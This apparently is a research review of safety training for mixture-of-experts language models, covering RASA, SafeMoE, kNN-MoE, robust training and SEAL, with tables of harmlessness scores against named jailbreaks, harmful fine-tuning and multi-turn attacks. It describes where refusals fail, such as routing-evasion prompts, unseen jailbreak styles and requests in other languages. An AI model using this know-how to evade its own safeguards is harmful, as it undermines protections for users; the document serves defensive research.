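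Averages over many tokens can hide larger changes, though, because if two tokens swap experts, every expert's total stays the same. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Router Prior Bias*, 2026) compared the experts selected for each token before and after fine-tuning Moonlight-16B on 20,000 coding examples. On average, only about three of a token's six experts (48%) stayed the same. When they penalised changes to the router's parameters, the figure was still 49%, so most of the change probably came from changes in the token vectors that the router scores.

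### How RASA works

RASA starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful intent. One is a plain request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak version that succeeds. In every round of training, the researchers check both answers again and discard any pair that no longer meets both conditions. The shared intent makes differences in routing less likely to come from the subject, although the two prompts still differ greatly in style.

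RASA then scores each expert much as SteerMoE does, by subtracting how often it activates on the refused requests from how often it activates on the jailbreaks. The highest-scoring experts are the jailbreak-implicated experts. The paper calls them "safety-critical", but SAFEx's safety-control experts are nearly the opposite group, because they activate often on plain harmful requests but not often on jailbreaks.

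RASA runs for three rounds, each with two steps:

1. It freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to answer the jailbreaks with refusals. Another language model writes varied refusals, so that the experts don't just memorise one sentence.
2. It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat the jailbreaks more like the refused requests.

For the router step, let $\bar{p}_{l,i}$ be expert i's average softmax score in layer l. With N layers, the loss is

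$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_i \bar{p}_{l,i}^{\,\text{refused}} \ln \frac{\bar{p}_{l,i}^{\,\text{refused}}}{\bar{p}_{l,i}^{\,\text{jailbreak}}}$$

Suppose the toy layer's average scores are (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) on refused requests and (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) on jailbreaks. Its loss is then 0.143, and would be zero if the two averages were equal. The router step is useful because training the experts can change later routing even when the router is frozen, which can send harmless requests to experts that have just learned to refuse.

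The router step resembles the shortcut, since it moves jailbreaks towards the routes of refused requests, but it doesn't make the model safe on its own. When Liang and colleagues trained only OLMoE's router, harmlessness was 0.18 against FlipAttack and 0.08 against DeepInception, both below the original model's scores. With the expert step alone, harmlessness was between 0.88 and 1.00 against the jailbreak used in training. The changed experts therefore seem to provide most of RASA's safety.

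These results also count somewhat against a pure routing shortcut, because imitating the average routing of refused requests did not produce refusals. A stronger test would be to train only the router directly on refusals, using an update similar to that of Yoon and colleagues.

### Did RASA need to train those particular experts?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the changed experts were necessary and sufficient for RASA's safety in OLMoE. To test necessity, they restored these experts to their original parameters, and harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92. To test sufficiency, they copied the changed experts into the original model, which raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

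Both tests confirm that the trained experts account for most of the improvement. They are much weaker evidence that RASA had to train these experts and not others, because the comparison with randomly chosen experts is unfair. Over a full training run, RASA selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, so about three-quarters of a random set would be experts it had never trained, and restoring those has no effect.

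The selection is also less precise than the paper suggests. The paper describes it as 10–15% of the experts in each layer, but between 86% and 96% of the experts selected during training were in the first four layers, so RASA trained at least 200 of the 256 experts in those layers. A fairer comparison would use random experts from the same layers.

The average activation difference was about equally large at every depth. Early layers ranked highest because their routing varied more from one batch of prompts to the next. Their experts may therefore be responding to the unusual words and characters in a jailbreak, not to anything specifically unsafe. Choosing experts by integrated gradients, a standard way of estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output, gave a similar set and almost the same harmlessness. This supports the selection but doesn't rule out that a different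 set would also work.

Training random experts is a more direct test. The table shows results for OLMoE after training on FlipAttack alone. "Harmless requests refused" is measured on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, and "maths" is accuracy on GSM8K.

| Parts trained | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 17% | 62% |
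| Jailbreak-implicated experts (RASA) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 12% | 66% |
| Random experts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 34% | 73% |
| All parameters | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 72% | 19% |

Random experts learned to refuse FlipAttack just as well, and the model also refused the two jailbreaks missing from its training. However, it refused more harmless requests too. When the researchers trained on the other two jailbreaks, the model refused far more harmless requests, at rates of 84% and 93%.

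Liang and colleagues take the success of random experts as further evidence of the shortcut, since a model can apparently become safe even if the experts that jailbreaks tend to activate aren't repaired. But they didn't restore the original routing in this model, so they can't tell whether its safety depended on rerouting. The simpler explanation is that many groups of experts can learn to trigger refusal. If so, an expert that safety training missed doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe, because other experts can outweigh it.

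### New jailbreaks, new requests and longer conversations

RASA protects a model well against the kinds of jailbreak it was trained on, and much less reliably against others. Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on one jailbreak at a time and tested each model on the other two. Harmlessness rose in six of the twelve tests and fell in the other six. Only two gains exceeded 0.10, both against DeepInception. Harmlessness rose from 0.10 to 0.58 for OLMoE trained on Persuasion, and from 0.04 to 0.50 for Qwen3 trained on FlipAttack.

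Training on all three jailbreaks together raised harmlessness to at least 0.98 against each in both models. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave OLMoE slightly lower scores, between 0.93 and 0.96. General ability changed little, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3.

Safety training carried over better to new harmful requests than to new kinds of jailbreak. The researchers trained OLMoE on requests from AdvBench and also tested it on different requests from another collection, StrongREJECT. After training on all three jailbreaks, harmlessness was 0.99 against FlipAttack, 0.97 against DeepInception and 0.87 against Persuasion, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the original model. Models trained on one jailbreak scored at least 0.96 against that jailbreak on the new requests, but only 0.18 to 0.55 against the others.

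Attacks spread over several turns were harder to defend against. Training on successful attacks from the MHJ dataset raised harmlessness on unseen MHJ conversations from 0.18 to 0.68 in OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 in Qwen3. Against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts to the model's answers, ordinary RASA raised OLMoE's harmlessness only from 0 to 0.20. A version trained on whole conversations reached between 0.45 and 0.55, so about half of the attacks still succeeded. Liang and colleagues couldn't determine whether these failures came from routing or from experts that had not learned enough.

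### Is restored routing a fair test?

The restoration experiment combines routing from one model with parameters from another, which never happens in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many experiments of this kind push a network into internal states it would not reach on its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier research that found the side effects grow with the distance between the original and altered states.

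Full fine-tuning moved the routing several times further from the original than RASA did, so restoring the original routing disturbed the fully fine-tuned model much more. RASA's loss of 0.04 to 0.06 was small partly because RASA had changed the routing so little.

A random routing change of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from disturbance in general. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) used a similar control in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*. They ran models on medical questions with and without a worked example in the prompt, and calculated how much of the difference in each layer came from routing alone. Adding this routing effect to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B changed the most likely next token in 3.1–4.0% of cases. Random noise of the same size changed it 58–74% as often, so most of the effect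 did not depend on which experts were chosen.

Caruzzo and colleagues studied fixed models and medical answers, so their percentages don't apply directly to refusals. They also found that the same kind of routing change matters more in some models than in others. The change was about 6% of the size of the main vector passing between layers in OLMoE, the highest of seven models, and 2% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The most detailed evidence for the shortcut therefore comes from a small model that is unusually sensitive to routing.

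General disturbance probably doesn't explain the whole fall. A badly disrupted model would tend to write nonsense, which a judge would seldom count as harmful help. Disturbing OLMoE's routing also doesn't always weaken its refusals. The model refused more often when Siddiky and colleagues disabled random experts, though it became less safe when Potraghloo and colleagues dropped the lowest-weighted ones.

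A bigger problem is that the fully fine-tuned model, after training on DeepInception, refused every harmless request in the XSTest subset and had a maths accuracy of 1%. Developers normally mix safety examples with many ordinary tasks to avoid this. A model that has learned to refuse almost everything may depend on routing differently from one that has learned to tell harmful and harmless requests apart. Liang and colleagues should repeat the experiment on a fully fine-tuned model that remains useful.

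They could also run the experiment in reverse by giving the original model the fully fine-tuned model's routing. A sharp rise in harmlessness would suggest that existing experts can produce the refusals, which would strongly support the shortcut explanation. If harmlessness barely changed, the new routing would matter only in combination with the new parameters.

The Routing-Evasion Attack optimises a prompt using access to the model's parameters, without forcing the routing. It succeeded on 85% of attempts against the original OLMoE, 60% against the fully fine-tuned model and 12% against RASA. Full fine-tuning evidently left a weakness that the ordinary jailbreak tests missed. But the study reports no similar attack designed without regard to routing, so neglected experts may not be the cause.

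### From jailbreaks to ordinary unfamiliar text

Jailbreak-implicated experts need not be rarely routed. RASA selects the experts whose use rises most in absolute terms, which favours those already used fairly often. In the original OLMoE, the selected experts' average activation rate was 1.1% on FlipAttack, 1.4% on DeepInception and 3.1% on Persuasion. These figures appear to be shares of all selections, and an even split would give each expert 1.6%. If so, the selected experts received on average between 0.7 and 2 times an even share, which is far from dominating the layer. The study doesn't report how many of them were rarely used on refused requests.

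RASA's protection mostly carried over from AdvBench to the new requests in StrongREJECT, which is somewhat reassuring about changes of subject. But both collections consist of English requests for obviously harmful help, so this is a much smaller change than going from everyday English to computer code or Swahili.

The failures on new jailbreaks look more like what the rare-expert hypothesis predicts. Training on one unusual style often left the model unprotected against another, and each style favoured some experts of its own. But protection transferred much better with randomly chosen experts. Poor transfer may therefore have more to do with how narrowly the model learned to refuse than with which experts the training missed.

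Language could matter more, because routing for different languages diverges strongly in a model's early layers, where RASA also found most of the experts it linked to jailbreaks. If English safety training lowers its loss partly by rerouting English requests, Swahili requests might keep their old routes and reach experts that the training left unsafe. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* gives a slight reason to take this seriously. After fine-tuning alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B spread Japanese text over the experts in its deepest layers just as unevenly as the base model did. That measure can't show whether the text went to the same experts, and the study didn't examine refusals.

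Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a model on English refusals mixed with ordinary tasks, then comparing how much the routing changes for harmful requests in English and Swahili. The shortcut would be a plausible cause of weaker Swahili refusals if the routing changed much less for the Swahili requests and if imposing a similar change on them restored refusals.

Some common fine-tuning methods freeze the router, so training can't adjust it to avoid an unsafe expert, although routing can still change indirectly. Lee and colleagues note that Unsloth, a widely used training tool, leaves the router untrained. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) recommends training the experts by default and adapting the router only when a task needs it.

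Holding the routes fixed prevents the shortcut but does not increase a rare expert's exposure. In reinforcement learning, some developers fix routes by replaying the experts that an earlier version of the model selected, which makes training more stable. *PR2* (2026) warns that this may keep gradients from reaching experts that would become active later.

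## Which training and routing methods reduce the risk?

Two methods clearly improve refusals in tests. SafeMoE keeps a model's routing of harmful requests close to the original during fine-tuning, and SEAL trains the shared experts, which process every token. Neither gives rarely chosen experts more safety training, and no study seems to have tested whether either improves refusals in another language. Other methods help routers or experts handle unfamiliar text better, but they were tested on accuracy and prediction loss rather than refusals.

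### Giving rare experts more safety training

Researchers have tried the most direct remedy for low exposure, which is to give extra safety training to experts that harmful requests seldom activate. This took a lot of compute, and many attacks still succeeded. The compute needed would grow with the number of experts, and even a tenth of the routed experts in Kimi K3.1 Pro would be over 8,000 networks.

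Developers could also change the routing during safety training so that more experts process the safety data. Suppose again that a layer picks 8 of 128 experts and the safety data has 10 million tokens, so an expert with a frequency of 0.0005 processes 5,000 of them. If training replaced one of the eight experts with a random unselected one on every tenth token, each unselected expert would gain about 8,300 tokens, raising the rare expert's total to about 13,300.

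Those extra tokens would be less useful than one might expect from their number, because most would be English tokens that the router would normally send elsewhere, while in use the expert might receive Swahili or code. Safety examples in Swahili would reach the expert through normal routing, and would also train attention and the router on Swahili text.

*MESA*, which spreads safety over more experts, has the aim closest to that of randomising routing during safety training. No published study seems to have tried such randomisation, or compared it with simply using more varied safety data. Such a comparison should also count refusals of harmless requests, because in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, OLMoE refused many more of these after the researchers trained randomly chosen experts.

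### Keeping harmful requests on their original routes

Customers often fine-tune a model for their own tasks after its developer has finished safety training, and this can change the model's routing. After fine-tuning, the router may send the same input to different experts, which is called routing drift. In routing shift, the model stays the same and the input changes.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measure drift on the last token x of a harmful request:

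$$d(x) = \sum_i q_i^{\text{orig}}(x) \ln \frac{q_i^{\text{orig}}(x)}{q_i^{\text{new}}(x)}$$

Here $q_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $q_i^{\text{new}}$ are the router's softmax scores for expert i before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the toy layer's scores change from (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10). The drift is 0.091, although the router still picks experts 1 and 2, so the measure detects changes in the scores before they alter the selection.

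OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were fine-tuned on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and separately on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together in both cases, and much more with the harmful examples. This correlation is weak evidence that drift causes the harm, since any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. SafeMoE provides a better test because it reduces the drift.

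The method first records the original model's router scores on 100 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, except that once per pass through the data it switches to a few steps that only reduce a penalty, which is the drift averaged over the 100 instructions and all layers. To compute this drift, the method divides the raw router scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the experts that the original model ranked highest. With τ = 0.5, for example, the toy layer's original scores become about (0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.01), so the top two experts hold 93% of the total instead of 80%.

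The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The first three models learned to summarise dialogues from the mixed data, and the other five trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
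| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE was least effective when OLMoE was fine-tuned to write database queries, where it reduced unsafe answers from 64% to 17%. In the two tasks with mixed data, performance stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning, and training took about 2% longer. The best of four defences not designed for mixture-of-experts models still left between 8% and 33% of answers unsafe, depending on the model and task.

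The method worked equally well when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters, even though the harmful examples could then change every expert, including those that refusal depends on. It reduced unsafe answers from 58% to 2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that routing plays a central role in safety.

Another possible explanation is that SafeMoE works partly by preserving the model's internal signal of harm, with stable routing as a by-product. A router's scores depend on the token vectors it receives, and the penalty steps can change the same parameters as the fine-tuning itself. These steps could therefore keep the scores steady by keeping the vectors for harmful requests close to what they were before fine-tuning. Forcing the original routes on an unprotected fine-tuned model would show how much the routes contribute by themselves.

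SafeMoE can preserve only the safety that the original model had. An expert that safety training missed stays as it was, and a jailbreak that worked before fine-tuning will probably still work. This may be why *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* found that SafeMoE gave only limited protection against jailbreaks, which it was not designed to prevent. All the main tests included harmful training examples, so the benefit after ordinary fine-tuning is less clear. The person doing the fine-tuning also has to apply the penalty. This suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out.

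In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues propose future work on disabling unsafe routes and training routers with safety in mind.

### Correcting the router while the model runs

Holding routes steady doesn't help if the original router sends unfamiliar text to the wrong experts. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) try to correct such choices with kNN-MoE, which looks up how the model should have routed similar tokens in the past. The method doesn't change any of the model's parameters.

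The researchers first run the model on a reference set of questions with correct answers. For each token, they adjust the router scores in all layers by one gradient step that makes the correct next token more likely. They store the adjusted scores in a memory, together with the token vector that each router received. When the model later processes a new token, each layer finds the most similar stored vector and mixes the two sets of scores:

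$$r_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{router}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{memory}}$$

The mixing weight λ is close to 1 when the stored vector is very similar to the new one and close to 0 when it is very different. The toy router's raw scores are (2.3, 1.8, 1.1, 0). If the memory returns (2.0, 1.0, 2.6, 0) and λ = 0.8, the mixed scores are (2.06, 1.16, 2.30, 0), so expert 3 replaces expert 2. With λ = 0.1, experts 1 and 2 still have the highest scores.

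Across six tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and programming, average accuracy rose from 26.8% to 27.5% in OLMoE, from 43.3% to 43.9% in gpt-oss-20b and from 52.9% to 53.7% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some gains were larger, such as Qwen3's rise from 62.5% to 66.7% on one set of medical questions. Training only the routers on the same reference data lowered average accuracy in all three models.

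The gains were mostly on text that was hard for the model to predict. On another medical test, OLMoE gained 6.3 points on the third of questions with the highest perplexity and lost 1.1 points on the third with the lowest. This supports the idea that routers choose worse experts on unfamiliar text, and is consistent with the small gains that Bandarkar and colleagues got by steering text in other languages towards the experts used for maths in English.

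Building the memory from 1,000 examples took about half an hour on one processor. The simplest version made OLMoE 14% slower and needed 80% more memory on the processor. A compressed version reduced these increases to about 4% and 9%, with nearly the same accuracy.

The main limitation is that the reference set has to resemble the text the model will receive. If nothing in the memory is similar, λ approaches zero and the original router's choice stands, so the method doesn't help with unanticipated input. It also favours whichever experts best predict the reference answers. If these answers contain no refusals, the method does not steer routing toward experts that produce refusals.

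Researchers could build the memory from harmful requests in Hindi paired with refusals. Because kNN-MoE changes only the routing, this would be another way to test whether routing contributes to the gap in refusals between languages.

### Making experts work on tokens they seldom receive

Developers could limit the damage when a router picks a second-best expert, instead of relying on it to always pick the best one. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that load balancing isn't enough to do this. An expert can receive its fair share of tokens and still perform poorly on a token that the router would normally send elsewhere.

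Their method changes pre-training so that the experts with the highest losses count for more. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\mu \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \mu_{l,i}\,R_{l,i}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, $R_{l,i}$ is the loss attributed to expert i in layer l, and the weights $\mu_{l,i}$ in each layer sum to one. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total while shifting the weights $\mu_{l,i}$ towards the experts with the highest attributed losses. To calculate $R_{l,i}$, the method multiplies each token's loss by the router's weight for the expert and by the size of the expert's output, then averages over all tokens in the batch.

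That last division biases the method against rare experts. Suppose the router's weight times the output size is always 1. An expert that runs on half of all tokens with a loss of 2 has an attributed loss of 1.0. One that runs on 1% of tokens with a loss of 4 has an attributed loss of 0.04, so the method puts more weight on the busy expert even though the rare one has twice the loss when it runs. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can't ensure enough data for experts that receive almost no tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens each expert processed would remove this bias, though the estimates for rare experts would be noisy.

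The researchers trained two sizes of model from scratch. In the smaller, with 32 experts per layer, the best setting raised the average score on seven tests from 54.0% to 55.2%. In the larger, with 64 experts, the average rose from 66.3% to 67.7%. The method adds negligible computation, but it has to be part of pre-training, so applying it to an existing model would need a separate test.

Some of the gain seems to come not from the changing weights but from counting tokens more heavily when their experts produce large outputs. In one version of the smaller model, the running average that determines the weights stayed at zero, so all experts kept equal weights. That version still beat ordinary training by 0.4 points on a five-test average, compared with 0.6 to 1.7 points for versions with changing weights.

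Teng and colleagues also tested misrouting directly by running the experts in the middle of the router's ranking for each token instead of the top-scoring ones. The average prediction loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249 with ordinary training and from 3.182 to 7.071 with the new method, a 4.3% smaller increase. Both misrouted models were practically unusable, with perplexity rising from about 24 to about 1,400 with ordinary training and about 1,200 with the new method.

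They then divided the experts into three groups by how many tokens each received:

| Experts | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the new method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 3.176 | 3.188 | 0.4% worse |
| Middle | 3.100 | 3.077 | 0.7% better |
| Least used | 3.072 | 3.058 | 0.4% better |

The changes are tiny, and the least-used experts improved less than moderately used ones. Surprisingly, the least-used experts already had the lowest loss under ordinary training. They may process easier tokens, such as punctuation, but there is no sign in the figures that they do poorly on the tokens the router normally sends them. The figures don't show how they would handle a sudden influx of unfamiliar tokens.

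On 60,000 examples from six families of tests that the models had not seen in training, the gap between the best and worst experts narrowed by 7%. However, the average loss was 0.2% higher than with ordinary training.

None of these tests measured refusals. An expert that predicts harmful text more accurately has a lower loss, but it could also make the model better at following harmful requests. To use this objective for safety, developers would have to apply it to a loss on safety examples, which nobody seems to have tried. RASA selectively trains the experts that successful jailbreaks activate, but these need not be rarely routed.

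### Putting safety where every token passes

Other parts of the model could also outweigh an expert that safety training missed. In SEAL, Meng and colleagues train only the shared experts. These process every token, so safety training always reaches them, and they still run when unfamiliar text changes the routing.

SEAL freezes the original model and adds small trainable matrices to each shared expert. These contain between 0.06% and 0.25% as many parameters as the model, and developers can merge them into it afterwards, so it runs no slower. Training uses about 41,000 pairs of answers in which people marked one answer as safer. The loss for a prompt x with safer answer $y_s$ and less safe answer $y_u$ is

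$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_0(y_s|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_0(y_u|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the trained model gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, σ is the sigmoid and β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safer answer by 5 and lowers the other answer's by 15, the bracket equals 20 and the loss falls to 0.13.

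A variant called SEAL++ adds a penalty for changing the parts of the shared experts that already respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Its results were usually close to those of SEAL. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with before and after SEAL. For the last column, the researchers disabled neurons in the routed experts that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They tried several ways of choosing these neurons, and the column shows the results for the most damaging one.

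| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Plain requests, routed neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

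The last column is most relevant to the rare-expert hypothesis because it shows what happens when routed experts fail to supply something that refusal needs. SEAL compensated for most of this damage in DeepSeek-MoE, where compliance fell by 60 percentage points, the largest effect in the study. However, the experiment reproduces only part of the concern, since the researchers chose neurons that respond to harmful prompts and did not replace the router's selection with experts that favour compliance.

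Protection against jailbreaks was much weaker, with falls of 8 to 23 points. When jailbreaks were combined with disabled routed neurons, SEAL made two models less safe, raising compliance from 58.2% to 62.1% in GLM and from 38.2% to 49.1% in Qwen3.5.

Meng and colleagues attribute the poor results in Qwen3.5 to its small shared expert, which has 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE. They also suggest that training the shared expert changes the routing in a way the damaged routed experts can't handle. The shared expert's gate may matter too, since it greatly reduces that expert's output in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model in the series.

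The largest drop in general ability was 1.4 points on the average of five tests, with SEAL++ in GLM. The tests cover maths, knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A comparison in Qwen1.5-MoE shows why the shared experts are a good place for safety training. The researchers trained the routed experts most active on harmful prompts with the same method, first using about as many trainable parameters as in the shared experts, then four to five times as many.

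| Experts trained | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Plain requests, shared and routed neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% | 26.3% |
| Three routed | 22.2% | 66.0% | 25.9% |
| Ten routed | 18.8% | 63.7% | 27.0% |
| Shared (SEAL++) | 13.1% | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Shared and three routed | 8.2% | 61.8% | 4.8% |

Training the shared experts worked better than training many more parameters in routed ones. Meng and colleagues found that routed experts received weaker gradients, as the formula for exposure predicts, but the result doesn't isolate exposure because a shared expert also contributes to every token of the test. Training both kinds of expert gave the lowest figure, 4.8%, but made the model somewhat more vulnerable to jailbreaks than training the shared experts alone. The paper's abstract describes training both as a combination with a router-level defence, but this experiment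 didn't change the router.

SEAL requires shared experts, so it can't be used on Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral or Meta's Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3.1 Pro has two shared experts per layer, but the largest model in the SEAL study had 35 billion parameters.

Even where SEAL applies, a shared expert may not produce refusals in every language, although it runs on every token. It learns to respond to the vectors in its training data, and the same request in Swahili may produce a weaker signal of harm. This matters in dense models, where Shin and Hwang's English safety training didn't make Qwen3-8B any safer in Swahili.

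### Which parts of the problem the methods address

The table sorts the methods by the part of the rare-expert hypothesis they address. It includes SafeStart, which runs all the usual experts at the start of an answer.

| Claim addressed | Method | Measured refusals or unsafe answers? | Unfamiliar input in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | Extra safety training for rare experts | Yes | Jailbreaks |
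| Low exposure | Random routing in safety training | No published test found | None |
| Routing shift | SafeMoE (limits drift only) | Yes | Harmful requests not used in the penalty |
| Routing shift | kNN-MoE | No | Science, medicine and code, with similar reference data |
| Unsafe behaviour | Distributionally robust training | No | Six families of unseen tests |
| Unsafe behaviour | RASA | Yes | New requests and jailbreaks |
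| Enough weight | SEAL | Yes | Jailbreaks |
| Enough weight | SafeStart | Yes | New requests |

None of the methods tested on different subjects has results on refusal, and the methods tested on refusal have no reported results in other languages. SEAL would be the easiest to test in other languages because Meng and colleagues have released the trained additions for all four of their models. Other researchers could translate the harmful requests and compare each model's refusals with and without the additions.
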